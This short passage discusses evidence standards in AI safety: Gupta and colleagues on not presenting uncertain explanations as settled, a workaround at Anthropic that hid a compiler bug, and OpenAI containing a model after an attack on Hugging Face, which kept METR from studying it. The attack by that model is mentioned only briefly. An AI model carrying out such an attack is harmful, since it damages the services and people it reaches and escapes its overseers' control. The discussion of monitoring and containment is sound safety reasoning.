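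Gupta and colleagues discuss the argument that waiting for strong evidence can be dangerous. Calls for more evidence delayed the regulation of tobacco, ozone-depleting chemicals and fossil fuels long after the harm was apparent. Gupta and colleagues agree that behavioural evidence can justify monitoring, further investigation and public disclosure, but they object to presenting an uncertain explanation as settled. Doing so can direct limited safety resources at the wrong problem, and repeated overclaiming damages the field's credibility.

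Acting on a flag can also hide its cause. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers found that the most probable token sometimes disappeared at temperature 0, and they added a workaround. The workaround also concealed a compiler bug, which surfaced in August 2025 when they removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem.

Containment may prevent an investigation. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model involved and closed it to research, so METR could not run it. Stopping a dangerous model may justify losing the chance to study it. An operator who expects to investigate later should keep a secure copy of the weights, software, prompts and answers, and decide in advance who may use them for controlled experiments.
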